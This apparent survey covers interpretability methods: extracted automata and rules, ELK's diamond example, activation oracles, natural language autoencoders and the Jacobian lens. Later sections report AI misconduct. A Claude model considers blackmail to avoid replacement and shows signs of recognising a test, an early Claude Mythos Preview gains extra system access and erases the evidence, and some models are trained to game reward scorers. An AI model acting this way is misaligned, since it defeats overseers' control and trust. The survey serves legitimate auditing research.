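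The network has to work with degrees of truth while it learns, but the final formula uses only true and false. In many systems, rounding from one to the other can change the result. If "and" means multiplication, two statements with the value 0.6 give 0.36, which rounds to false, although each statement rounds to true. Bizzaro and Daniele use Gödel's logic, where "and" takes the smaller value and "or" the larger, so two values of 0.6 give 0.6, which rounds to true. For every formula in this logic, rounding the inputs gives the same answer as rounding the output, as long as no value is exactly 0.5. The extracted formula therefore has perfect fidelity at every stage of training.

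They report strong results on tabular data, where the terms of the formula are columns such as age or income. For images, they put the formula on top of an ordinary neural network that recognises what is in the picture, and train the two together. The guarantee then covers only the formula, and whatever the ordinary network uses to tell a 3 from an 8 stays in its weights.

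## What a converted form can hide or get wrong

A program or set of rules can match a network on every test and still mislead people about how the network works or what it will do next. How much this matters depends on what the conversion is for. In *Fool's Gold* (1994), John Kolen accepts that extracting an automaton from a network is harmless if the engineer then discards the network, because the automaton must then be judged on its own merits. He objects to using the automaton to explain what the network is doing.

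### Who chose the states?

Researchers who extract an automaton from a recurrent network usually treat nearby vectors as one state. Kolen points out that this conflicts with how automata theory defines a state. Two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs, and vectors that are close now may not stay close.

One of his examples is a system whose whole state is a number between 0 and 1. At each step the system doubles the number, then subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more. An observer writes A when the number is in the lowest third of the range, B in the middle third and C in the highest. Starting from 0.1, the system passes through 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, so the observer writes A, A, B, C, B, A, B. Here A leads once to A and twice to B, and B leads once to C and once to A. The system follows an exact rule, but an automaton with these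 three states would seem to move at random. Smaller regions only delay the problem, because two numbers that differ by 0.001 are more than a quarter of the range apart after eight steps.

Kolen shows the same behaviour in a recurrent network with three units. He started it from a thousand points, all within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step they no longer all produced the same output, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region that the network visits.

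He also imagines watching a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. At regular intervals, the observer writes "r" if the dot is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. A steadily turning wheel produces a run of r's and then a run of l's, such as rrrlll or rrrllll, whose lengths differ by at most one. The length of the runs depends on the wheel's speed. No finite automaton can recognise the full set of these sequences, because it would need to count runs of any length. A machine with a stack can do it by adding a token for every r and removing one for every l.

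Kolen then divides the circle into three regions instead of two, so that each turn of the wheel produces three runs of almost equal length. The stack machine uses up its tokens on the second run and has none left to compare with the third. Recognising this collection takes a more powerful kind of machine, although the wheels are the same. Kolen concludes that the researcher's bias is what makes a system equivalent to a finite automaton.

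Kolen's wheel example makes his case look stronger than it is. The wheel has no task, so no way of dividing the circle is better than another. A trained network produces answers, and a bad division will get some of them wrong. L*, the algorithm Weiss and colleagues used, also comes close to Kolen's definition of a state, because it keeps two strings in the same state only while the network gives the same answers for every continuation tested. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, report faithful automata for networks trained on each language in the standard test set.

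However, a finite automaton can process every language in that set. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, explain that recurrent networks can also learn languages that no finite automaton can process. An automaton extracted from such a network will be wrong about some strings, however many states it has. Weiss and colleagues saw signs of this with balanced brackets, where each counterexample added another level of nesting. It is therefore reasonable to assume for some tasks that a network has a limited number of states, but extraction can't prove that it does.

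### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Most conversions leave something out, because an exact copy of a network is usually as hard to read as the network. MIPS simplifies the weights before it writes a program, and Huang and colleagues remove parts that have little effect on the output. A part that has little effect on the inputs the researchers tried may have a larger effect on others.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters. They trained small two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, using 20 kinds of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The models had to predict the next closing bracket, even when its opening bracket was ten or more positions back. They were always right when they had seen the pattern of opening and closing in training, and almost always right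 when the pattern was new. When the nesting was deeper than in training, they were right about 75% of the time.

The trained models seem to work much as a programmer might have planned. The first layer calculates how deeply each bracket is nested, and the second uses this depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the vectors that the second layer uses for its search, keeping only the directions in which they vary most. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but it often went wrong on new patterns, where the original stayed nearly perfect.

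Their analysis suggests that the simplified vectors preserve coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lose finer distinctions. Two short strings show why that might go unnoticed:

```
( [ { }          next: ]
( [ { ( ) }      next: ]
```

In both strings, the square bracket at depth 2 should close next. Suppose a model always closes the most recent opening bracket at an even depth. In the first string that is the square bracket, so the model gets it right. In the second it is the round bracket at depth 4, which has already closed, so the model wrongly predicts another ")". Anyone who tested the model only on strings like the first would think it had learned the right rule.

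Another simplification by Friedman and colleagues, which forced the second layer's attention to use only one position instead of averaging over many, had the opposite effect. The simplified model was a faithful copy of the original in every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. A converted form can therefore make a network look more reliable than it is, which is worse for a safety inspector than making it look less reliable.

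They found a similar gap in somewhat larger models that predict the next character of computer code. When the models were trained on Java, their simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The drop was largest for names that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on these names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. This head seems to use the same copying mechanism as one of the extracted programs. But they found no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because human programmers leave other clues about which bracket comes next.

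Part of the problem may be the choice of examples. Friedman and colleagues used 1,000 training strings to choose which directions to keep, and they accept that a more varied sample might have preserved more of what the model needs. They doubt this would always be enough, because a feature can account for very little of the variation between vectors and still be essential in rare cases. They also simplified only one component at a time. A full conversion simplifies many, so its errors on unfamiliar inputs could well be larger.

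### Many explanations that fit

Testing on unfamiliar inputs can't help when two explanations give the same answer for every input. The logical operation XOR is true when exactly one of A and B is true, and there is more than one way to calculate it:

```
(A or B) and not (A and B)
(A and not B) or (B and not A)
```

Both formulas give the right answer in all four cases, but only the first computes whether A and B are both true. A network that computes XOR might use either method or a different one.

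In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and was small enough for a program to search exhaustively. The search found 85 parts that could compute XOR without the rest of the network. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to interpret each part's neurons as logic gates, which gives more than 45,000 candidate explanations of the network.

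Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that correspond to its steps. They tested each match by changing the neurons' activations. Suppose A is true and B is false, and a researcher thinks that certain neurons represent "A and B" in the first formula. She gives those neurons the activations they have when A and B are both true. Making "A and B" true changes the formula's answer from true to false, so if she is right, the network's answer should change too. The team tried two algorithms and found 159 sets of matches that passed every such test, including some for each algorithm.

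As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. However, the number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, at least up to four, which suggests that a network has fewer possible explanations when it must compute more.

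That is a reason for hope about large models, which do many things at once. XOR is also unusually likely to have many competing explanations, because it has only four input combinations on which two explanations could differ. Méloux and colleagues admit that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show that it does. They also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 parts in its last few layers alone that could each do those layers' share of the job.

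One could also reply that nobody needs a unique explanation. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. Similarly, if a set of rules agrees with a bank's network about every possible applicant, an inspector can use the rules to check the bank's decisions, whatever happens inside the network. But an engineer who tries to remove the step "A and B" from a network that never calculates it will damage something else.

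### Concepts without a name

All these conversions use a vocabulary that people chose beforehand, such as brackets, letters or true-or-false inputs. If the network relies on a concept that isn't in that vocabulary, the converted form can only approximate it.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could accurately recover many human chess concepts from its activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't have.

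Researchers studying AlphaZero represented a concept as a vector. Before AlphaZero moves, it explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones, and searched for a vector that matched AlphaZero's activations better throughout the preferred line than in the others, using as few non-zero numbers as possible. They kept a vector only if example positions of the concept helped another AI system play similar positions better, and if the vector contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones.

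The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives an example in which White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back row and begins to regroup on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but they warn that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

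In the final test, four leading grandmasters tried to solve chess puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to other puzzles, and then tried a new set. Their share of correct moves rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%.

The results are encouraging but far from conclusive. Schut and colleagues describe no control group of players who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles. Judging by the percentages, each player also probably had only a dozen or so puzzles in each set. The smallest rise, from 38% to 44%, matches one more correct answer out of sixteen.

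If the grandmasters did learn something new, they learned it from examples, without a definition. A logician could add a predicate called Concept17 to a formal language and define it by its vector. Inference rules would work on it, but nobody could tell from the formula what it meant. A program limited to existing chess terms might do more harm, because it would produce a readable rule, perhaps about improving the queen's position, that leaves out the reason for the move. The grandmasters' progress suggests that people can sometimes extend their vocabulary instead, at least if they are among the world's best at the subject.

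### Newton's law, found and missed

Two attempts to get a law of physics out of a network gave opposite results. In 2022 Pablo Lemos and others trained a network on 30 years of data about how the Sun, the planets and the large moons move. They then used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on the forces that the network calculated. The formula it found was equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation,

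F = GMm / r²

where M and m are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted their orbits very well, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. Its force predictions were poor, and symbolic regression on them produced a formula that made no physical sense. When they repeated this with other groups of solar systems, they got different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's.

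The experiments differ in more than their results.

| | Lemos and others | Vafa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Motions of real bodies that all attract one another | Simulated planets that are attracted only by their sun |
| Physics built into the network | Forces between pairs of bodies, and Newton's second and third laws of motion | None |
| What the network had to learn | How strong each force is, and the mass of each body | The next position in a sequence |
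| Source of the formula | Forces that the network used for its own predictions | Forces that the network output after further training |

Lemos and others built their network so that it could predict a planet's path only by calculating forces, so the search for a formula could begin with those forces. Kolen might complain that the researchers had supplied the structure. They had supplied much of it, but not the masses of the bodies or the way gravity weakens with distance. If gravity had weakened with the cube of the distance, the same design could have led to a different formula.

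The transformer didn't need to use forces to predict the orbits. The simulated planets didn't attract one another, so each moved in an ellipse around its sun. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the geometry of ellipses decades before Newton explained the ellipses with gravity. A network trained on thousands of such orbits could likewise predict a planet's next position from the shape of its path and its speed.

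It may also have lacked some information it needed for the later task. Dividing the force on a planet by the planet's mass gives its acceleration, GM/r², which doesn't depend on that mass. A planet twice as heavy would therefore follow practically the same orbit, even though the force on it is twice as great. The only sign of the difference would be a tiny wobble in the sun's position. This could explain some of the disagreement between solar systems, but it wouldn't explain the poor results along a single orbit, where the mass stays the same and the force should point at the sun and weaken with distance.

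The failure to find Newton's law could mean that the transformer lacked it or that the method missed it. The method, which Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe, trains a network on many small, artificial tasks that depend only on the true state of some system, then examines how the network generalizes to new cases. The probe doesn't search the activations for a law. For the board game Othello, for example, they arbitrarily labeled each position 0 or 1 and trained the network on a few of them. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and a network that relies on the position should give those sequences the same label. It should also be able to give different labels to different positions. The networks they tested tended to treat different positions alike if the same moves were legal in both.

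This doesn't conflict with earlier probes reading the board from an Othello network's activations, because a network can hold information about the board without relying on it to learn something new. The same could be true of the transformer and gravity, so something inside it may still resemble Newton's law despite Vafa and colleagues' results. But those results are good evidence that the transformer doesn't apply a single law of force to new problems, and most people would want a model that understood gravity to do so. The simplest explanation is that it never learned the law because it could predict the orbits using ellipses alone.

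### Telling good conversions from bad ones

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes reverse engineering a network as a cycle. Researchers divide the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal against the network's behaviour. If the proposal fails, they revise it and test it again.

The most direct way to test whether a network uses the steps in a converted form is to change its activations and see how its output changes. With the transformer, a researcher could look for activations that seem to represent the pull of the sun and increase them. If the network uses them as a force, the path it predicts should bend more sharply. Similarly, if the network that adds binary numbers works like the program extracted from it, changing its stored carry should change the next digit.

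A successful intervention can also mislead. Makelov and others argued in 2023 that some interventions activate a dormant pathway, a part of the network that can affect the output but plays no role in its normal operation. The resulting change in output creates the illusion that the researcher has found the mechanism. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answer that this definition of an illusion would also rule out explanations that seem good. They also attribute the cases Makelov and others found to the way that team trained and evaluated its method. Even without dormant pathways, the XOR network shows that two different algorithms can pass every intervention researchers try, so a failed intervention is more informative than a successful one.

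New inputs are most useful when competing explanations predict different results for them. A heavy planet passing close to a lighter one would help distinguish a network that had learned gravity from one that had learned only ellipses, because the heavy planet would pull the lighter one off its ellipse. More ordinary orbits wouldn't separate the two. Astronomers discovered Neptune in 1846 because its gravity had disturbed the orbit of Uranus in this way. If the transformer predicted such a disturbance without having seen one in training, that would be strong evidence that it had learned more than ellipses.

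Such inputs are easier to find with two conversions of the same network. Suppose a bank's inspector extracts one set of rules that refuses applicants with low incomes and another that refuses applicants from certain postcodes. The two sets might agree about every past applicant, if the applicants with low incomes were the same ones who lived in those postcodes. She can then test the network on an invented applicant with a high income and one of those postcodes, and check the network's output. Weiss and colleagues' program found its counterexamples in much the same way.

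The two conversions should come from different methods, though. Zhang and colleagues found that separately developed language models, such as Qwen2.5-7B and a DeepSeek model of similar size, share many AND and OR patterns, especially those with only one or two phrases, and they cite this as evidence for the patterns. The shared patterns are therefore unlikely to be quirks of one network, but the same procedure produced both lists and could have distorted both in the same way. Similarly, everyone who divides Kolen's wheels into three regions will find the same kind of language because of that division, so their agreement is not evidence about the wheels.

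## Whether a translator of internal states can be trusted

Rules extracted from a network describe how it would treat any input. Someone supervising an AI system while it works may instead want a record of what it currently believes and is trying to do, which Chalmers calls a thought log. A second system would take computational facts about the first, such as its weights, activations and inputs, and list the first system's beliefs, goals and credences (degrees of belief) as they change. In his chess example, the log contains the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

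### What a log of thoughts would contain

Researchers can already produce something like a log of concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a short list of active units from a very large set. Chalmers discusses one for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that has 34 million units, with only around 100 active at a time. One unit responds especially to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge.

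Suppose the bank's inspector sees that the units for "loan", "refusal" and "immigrant" are active. The system might believe that banks often refuse loans to immigrants, or it might have the goal of refusing them loans. Chalmers uses a similar belief and goal to show that a log has to include the whole proposition and the system's attitude to it.

A complete log of a system's beliefs would be infinite, because anyone who believes "Greg lives in Italy" arguably also believes "Greg lives in Italy or Napoleon was Dutch", and any other claim could replace the one about Napoleon. Chalmers suggests logging only active judgements, only the most significant attitudes, or only those that match a query. The last option is translation on demand, so the inspector would again have to know what to ask.

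Some contents can't be expressed in any sentence. A mouse's internal map of its surroundings can be right or wrong without consisting of sentences, and an AI system might represent things that human languages can't express. AlphaZero's way of regrouping its pieces across the whole board may be an example. Chalmers would still log such contents, in a new notation if necessary, and accepts that the notation may capture them imperfectly.

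The project doesn't require AI systems to have minds because, as Chalmers points out, even a thermostat represents one temperature and aims at another. One objection is that what a state represents can depend on the system's surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid people call "water" has a different chemical composition, so their "water" thoughts are about a different substance than ours. A log that uses only activations would miss this difference, though it could instead record a description such as "the clear liquid around here".

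Unreliability seems a more serious problem. If a model's answer changes with the wording of the question, the model may have no stable belief, and a log that lists one would be misleading. Chalmers compares such a model to people who are somewhere between believing a thing and not believing it. He also concedes that a sophisticated AI system could evade a log.

### The diamond and the camera

To train a translator that reads an AI system's beliefs, researchers need examples with known answers. These are easy to get for board games and simple stories, but much harder for realistic situations. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains what could go wrong if people train a translator on the cases they can check and then rely on it for the rest.

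"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the vault camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and some might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

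If the predictor correctly forecasts what a hacked camera will show, it must represent the hacking somehow. The researchers would therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train the reporter on plans from a weaker AI system, which tampers with the camera only in obvious ways, so people know the right answers.

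Two different reporters would get all of these questions right. A direct translator translates the predictor's model of the world into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in the room, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether it is on the pedestal. A human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

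| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on the pedestal | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and secretly hacks the camera | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

Training can't separate the two reporters if the data contains only cases like the first two. People could stage some secret thefts, but not those too clever for them to think of. If the people who supply the answers make a mistake, training will even favour the human simulator, because the simulator makes the same mistake.

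The argument shows that training could produce a human simulator, not that it would. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate directly, since the predictor already represents what is going on. But they want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any training method that has one plausible way of failing. People with a less demanding standard can still conclude from the example that a reporter's perfect score on questions they can check is weak evidence that its other answers are correct.

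The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that uses pairs of worlds with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator must give the same answers for both, so training could reward reporters that are sensitive to what really happened. But a reporter could earn this reward by reacting to any difference between the two worlds, even one unrelated to the diamond.

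### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Researchers have meanwhile built translators for real language models. Patchscopes, a method from 2024 that needs no training, takes an activation from one run of a model and inserts it into a different prompt, which the same model then continues. The same year, Alexander Pan and others introduced LatentQA, which trains a model to answer questions about activations. They took their examples from conversations in which the original model had been told, for instance, to act like a pirate, so they knew the right answer to a question about its tone.

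Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle is a language model that receives a question in English and one or more activations from another model, usually its own original version. The question contains a placeholder for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds the activation v to the oracle's own vector h at that placeholder:

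h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

Dividing v by its length |v| and multiplying by |h| makes it as long as h, so activations from any source have a suitable strength. The training set has about a million examples. Some are questions about a model's instructions, and others are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. In most, the oracle must predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. Researchers can generate as many of these prediction examples as they like, because any text supplies the answers.

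Models with a known secret make a good test. Other researchers had trained twenty copies of Google's Gemma 2 to help a user guess a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside a model. In another test, a model followed coded instructions that it wouldn't reveal, and the oracle scored 59% against 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, however, having the model finish a line that began with words like "The secret is" worked better than the oracle. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the oracle often guesses wrong and tends to answer even when its confidence is low.

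### Reading the activations or guessing from the words

A correct answer doesn't prove that an oracle has read the model's state. Activations contain a lot of information about the surrounding words, so the oracle may reconstruct the text and answer from that, as any reader could. Researchers call this text inversion.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested whether an oracle could tell from a model's activations that a problem was missing information. The researchers gave the model pairs of problems, one complete and one not. For example, one version gave the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other gave only its area. They then gave the oracle the activations at neutral phrases that fitted both versions, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle made the same judgement about both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified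 the missing information, and 59% of the time it reported that something was missing from a complete problem. The activations at such a phrase may carry little trace of what the problem left out, in which case no translator could have done much better.

Many of the oracle's other answers were vague or invented. A language model judge rated 49.4% of 77 answers about reasoning problems as vague or generic. For a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle brought up the letters of the word BANANA. When the researchers asked it to predict the results of sums, it kept giving 10 and 12, even when the right answer was −8369.

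An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge rather than from the activations it receives. Jakkli and colleagues used an oracle, a retrained copy of the Chinese model Qwen3, to test whether Qwen3 was withholding information about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle revealed censored facts, but it did so even more readily when it received no activations. It did better in a test where the researchers shifted a model's activations slightly towards talking like a pirate. The oracle detected the change, while a language model that read only the resulting text did not.

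Newer methods have reduced some of these faults. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) had a language model cut a written chain of reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. This and a few other changes to the training raised the oracles' score for avoiding invented details from 68.8% to 84.6%, though the researchers say the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

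*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes text inversion an explicit step. Its system first reconstructs the source text from an activation, and a separate model then answers questions from the reconstruction. This improved recovery of the gist by up to 17.1 percentage points over the best earlier method, and recovery of details by up to 9.3 points. An auditor can inspect the reconstruction, which makes mistakes easier to catch. But she usually already has the original text and wants to know how the model interpreted it.

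Asking the same question several times helps an auditor decide which answers to trust. In the secret-word game, Bauer and colleagues found that a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they drew ten answers per case and kept a word only if at least eight agreed, they kept a word in 19.4% of cases, and 94.3% of those words were right. Out of 100 cases, the auditor would get about 18 right answers and one wrong one, instead of 47 right and 53 wrong. Repetition can't expose mistakes that a translator makes every time, as a human simulator would.

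### Descriptions that can rebuild a vector

The oracles learn partly from questions that somebody has to write and answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes a way to train a translator mostly without such questions. One copy of a language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector into a description in English. Another copy, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the original vector from that description alone. Training minimizes the difference between the two vectors. Both copies first learn from Claude's summaries of the text before each activation, because otherwise the verbalizer produces nonsense.

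The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean vector)

A reconstructor that always produced the mean vector would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. After learning from the summaries, the system typically scored 0.3 to 0.4, and by the end of training it reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions have helped find real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the question was in English but the answer was still in another language.

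However, a substantial share of the claims in the descriptions are false, and this share stayed roughly the same throughout training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a chronicle, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that doesn't appear in the text. Claims were more likely to be true if they were about general themes rather than specific details, or if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

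Such mistakes are unsurprising, because training rewards a description for identifying the vector. Even the name of the wrong Korean chronicle helps the reconstructor approximate it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false claims harmed the reconstruction less than deleting true ones. However, deleting false claims related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated false claims.

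A translator's description can identify an internal state without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier decoder by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple probes classified the same activations better than the decoder did. Chalnev concluded that the high score mostly confirmed that the cycle from activation to description and back worked, "not that the descriptions are good".

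Most of the information in Anthropic's descriptions must be in their ordinary meaning rather than in an arbitrary code, because paraphrasing them or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstruction. The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change what the model wrote. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, turned both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model switched to a mouse rhyme about half the time.

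Translators can also be tested on models with known secrets. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) translated only the difference between the activations of a secret-word model and those of the original model. This recovered the secret word for most of the models.

Auditors often want to know things that nobody can check directly. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. It didn't, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for what the model believed. They instead compared how often such descriptions appeared, and found them more often in tests than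 in ordinary use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. The method flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that these experiments show some state in the model tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. This is a weaker claim than saying the model believes it is in a test. A verbalizer could produce the same pattern of results by recovering the scenario from the activations and then adding what a suspicious reader would think of it. Such a verbalizer would closely resemble the human simulator.

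Developers commonly use these translators to audit models before release, according to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). In one case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to gain extra access to a computer system and then removed the evidence. The translator's output described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. Auditors can confirm from ordinary records that the model removed the evidence, so only the claim about its motive depends on the translation.

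### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a method, the Jacobian lens, that doesn't need a translator model. It shows which words an activation makes the language model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change to the activations would affect the last layer at the same and all later positions. They average this effect over many positions in 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, J. Multiplying an activation by its layer's J and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary.

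Suppose an activation is (2, 1). If raising its first number by 1 raises the score for "halfway" by 3 on average, and raising its second number by 1 lowers that score by 1, then "halfway" scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, ignoring a rescaling step. Averaging over many prompts separates the model's general tendency to produce a word from how it uses that word in one particular text. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

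The researchers also tried the lens on models that had been trained to misbehave. In a model trained to exploit the biases of the systems that score its answers, the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick".

The lens covers only words that are a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. It also cannot read most of what the model represents. Gurnee and colleagues found that when they suppress the part the lens can read, the model can still speak fluently and make many automatic inferences but struggles with more complex reasoning. If that is right, the lens reads a small part of the model's activity that matters a good deal to an auditor.

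The lens lists concepts instead of writing sentences, so it can't produce a false sentence. But the auditor has to work out for herself what proposition connects the concepts. "Secretly" and "trick" might well also appear when a model is reading a novel about a con artist.

### How much of a model's knowledge these tools reach

Karvonen and colleagues provide one of the few relevant measurements. They trained models on made-up biographies of 100 people, such as Maria Silva, whose favourite food might be pizza. They then gave each model only the words "My name is Maria Silva" and asked an oracle that reads the model's internal states what her favourite food was. For three open models, the oracle was right about 14% of the time, while the models themselves were right more than 80% of the time when asked directly. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle was right 35% of the time.

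The oracle's limitations only partly explain the low figure. The facts about Maria are stored in the model's weights, and reading her name need not activate her favourite food. In a similar experiment, even probes trained for the purpose reached only 25%. The models' knowledge was also fragile, since they did little better than chance when the researchers rephrased the questions as yes-or-no questions. A translator of activations can recover only what a particular prompt has activated. Questioning the model directly, as GPTKB does, may work better for knowledge stored in the weights.

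Asking a model directly can also fail to bring out what it knows. In 2025 Zorik Gekhman and others gave models questions, each with several right and wrong answers. They compared how well the models' own probabilities and a probe on the models' activations ranked the right answers above the wrong ones. The probe generally did better, so the models held facts that their probabilities didn't reflect. In some cases the probe identified the right answer, but the model never produced it in repeated attempts. This shows that models can know things they don't state, but the probe could identify the right answer only because it was already on the list.

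None of these results shows what percentage of a model's knowledge a translator captures, because nobody has a complete list of that knowledge to compare against. The 0.6 to 0.8 for natural language autoencoders measures variation between vectors, not knowledge, and a fact can account for very little of that variation and still determine whether a plan is safe.

### A sentence or a formula

Most of these translators produce English, while propositional probes produce formulas such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). A formula makes some errors easier to see. If the text says that Greg is a nurse, WorksAs(Greg, physicist) is wrong, whereas "The model is thinking about people and their jobs" is hard to prove wrong and tells the auditor almost nothing. If a translator produces LivesIn(Greg, Italy) at one word and LivesIn(Greg, Canada) at another, a program can detect the conflict using the rule that people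 live in one country. To check thousands of claims in English, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to use another language model as the judge, and it sometimes made mistakes.

A formula can also hide an error, because its vocabulary is fixed. If the only available predicate is LivesIn, a translator can either record a man with a flat in Milan as living in Italy or leave him out, and the auditor won't see that neither is quite right. Nobody would have thought to include a predicate for users whose first language is secretly Russian, but the verbalizer could express that idea without anyone suggesting it, because it writes in English.

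An auditor could use English descriptions to find something suspicious, then write the suspicion as a formula and train a probe to detect it in cases where she knows the answer. That would protect her from vague descriptions and many invented ones. It wouldn't help if a thief had secretly hacked the camera, because a human simulator can produce On(diamond, pedestal) as easily as "The diamond is on the pedestal". A solver would then accept the formula as a premise.

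## Where formal logic improves results, and where it does not

A solver cannot check whether a premise about a diamond is true. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where the premises are axioms and definitions that mathematicians choose. Formal logic should therefore help in mathematics more than almost anywhere else, and AI systems that use it now compete there with systems that reason in ordinary language.

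### Lean and AlphaProof

In Lean, a mathematician writes a statement and its proof as code:

```
theorem order_irrelevant (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` states that a + b equals b + a for any natural numbers a and b. The part after it is the proof, which here only cites a theorem from Lean's library. A small program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement. If any step in a longer proof fails, the kernel rejects the proof. An author has to mark any gap with the word "sorry", so readers can easily search for unfinished parts.

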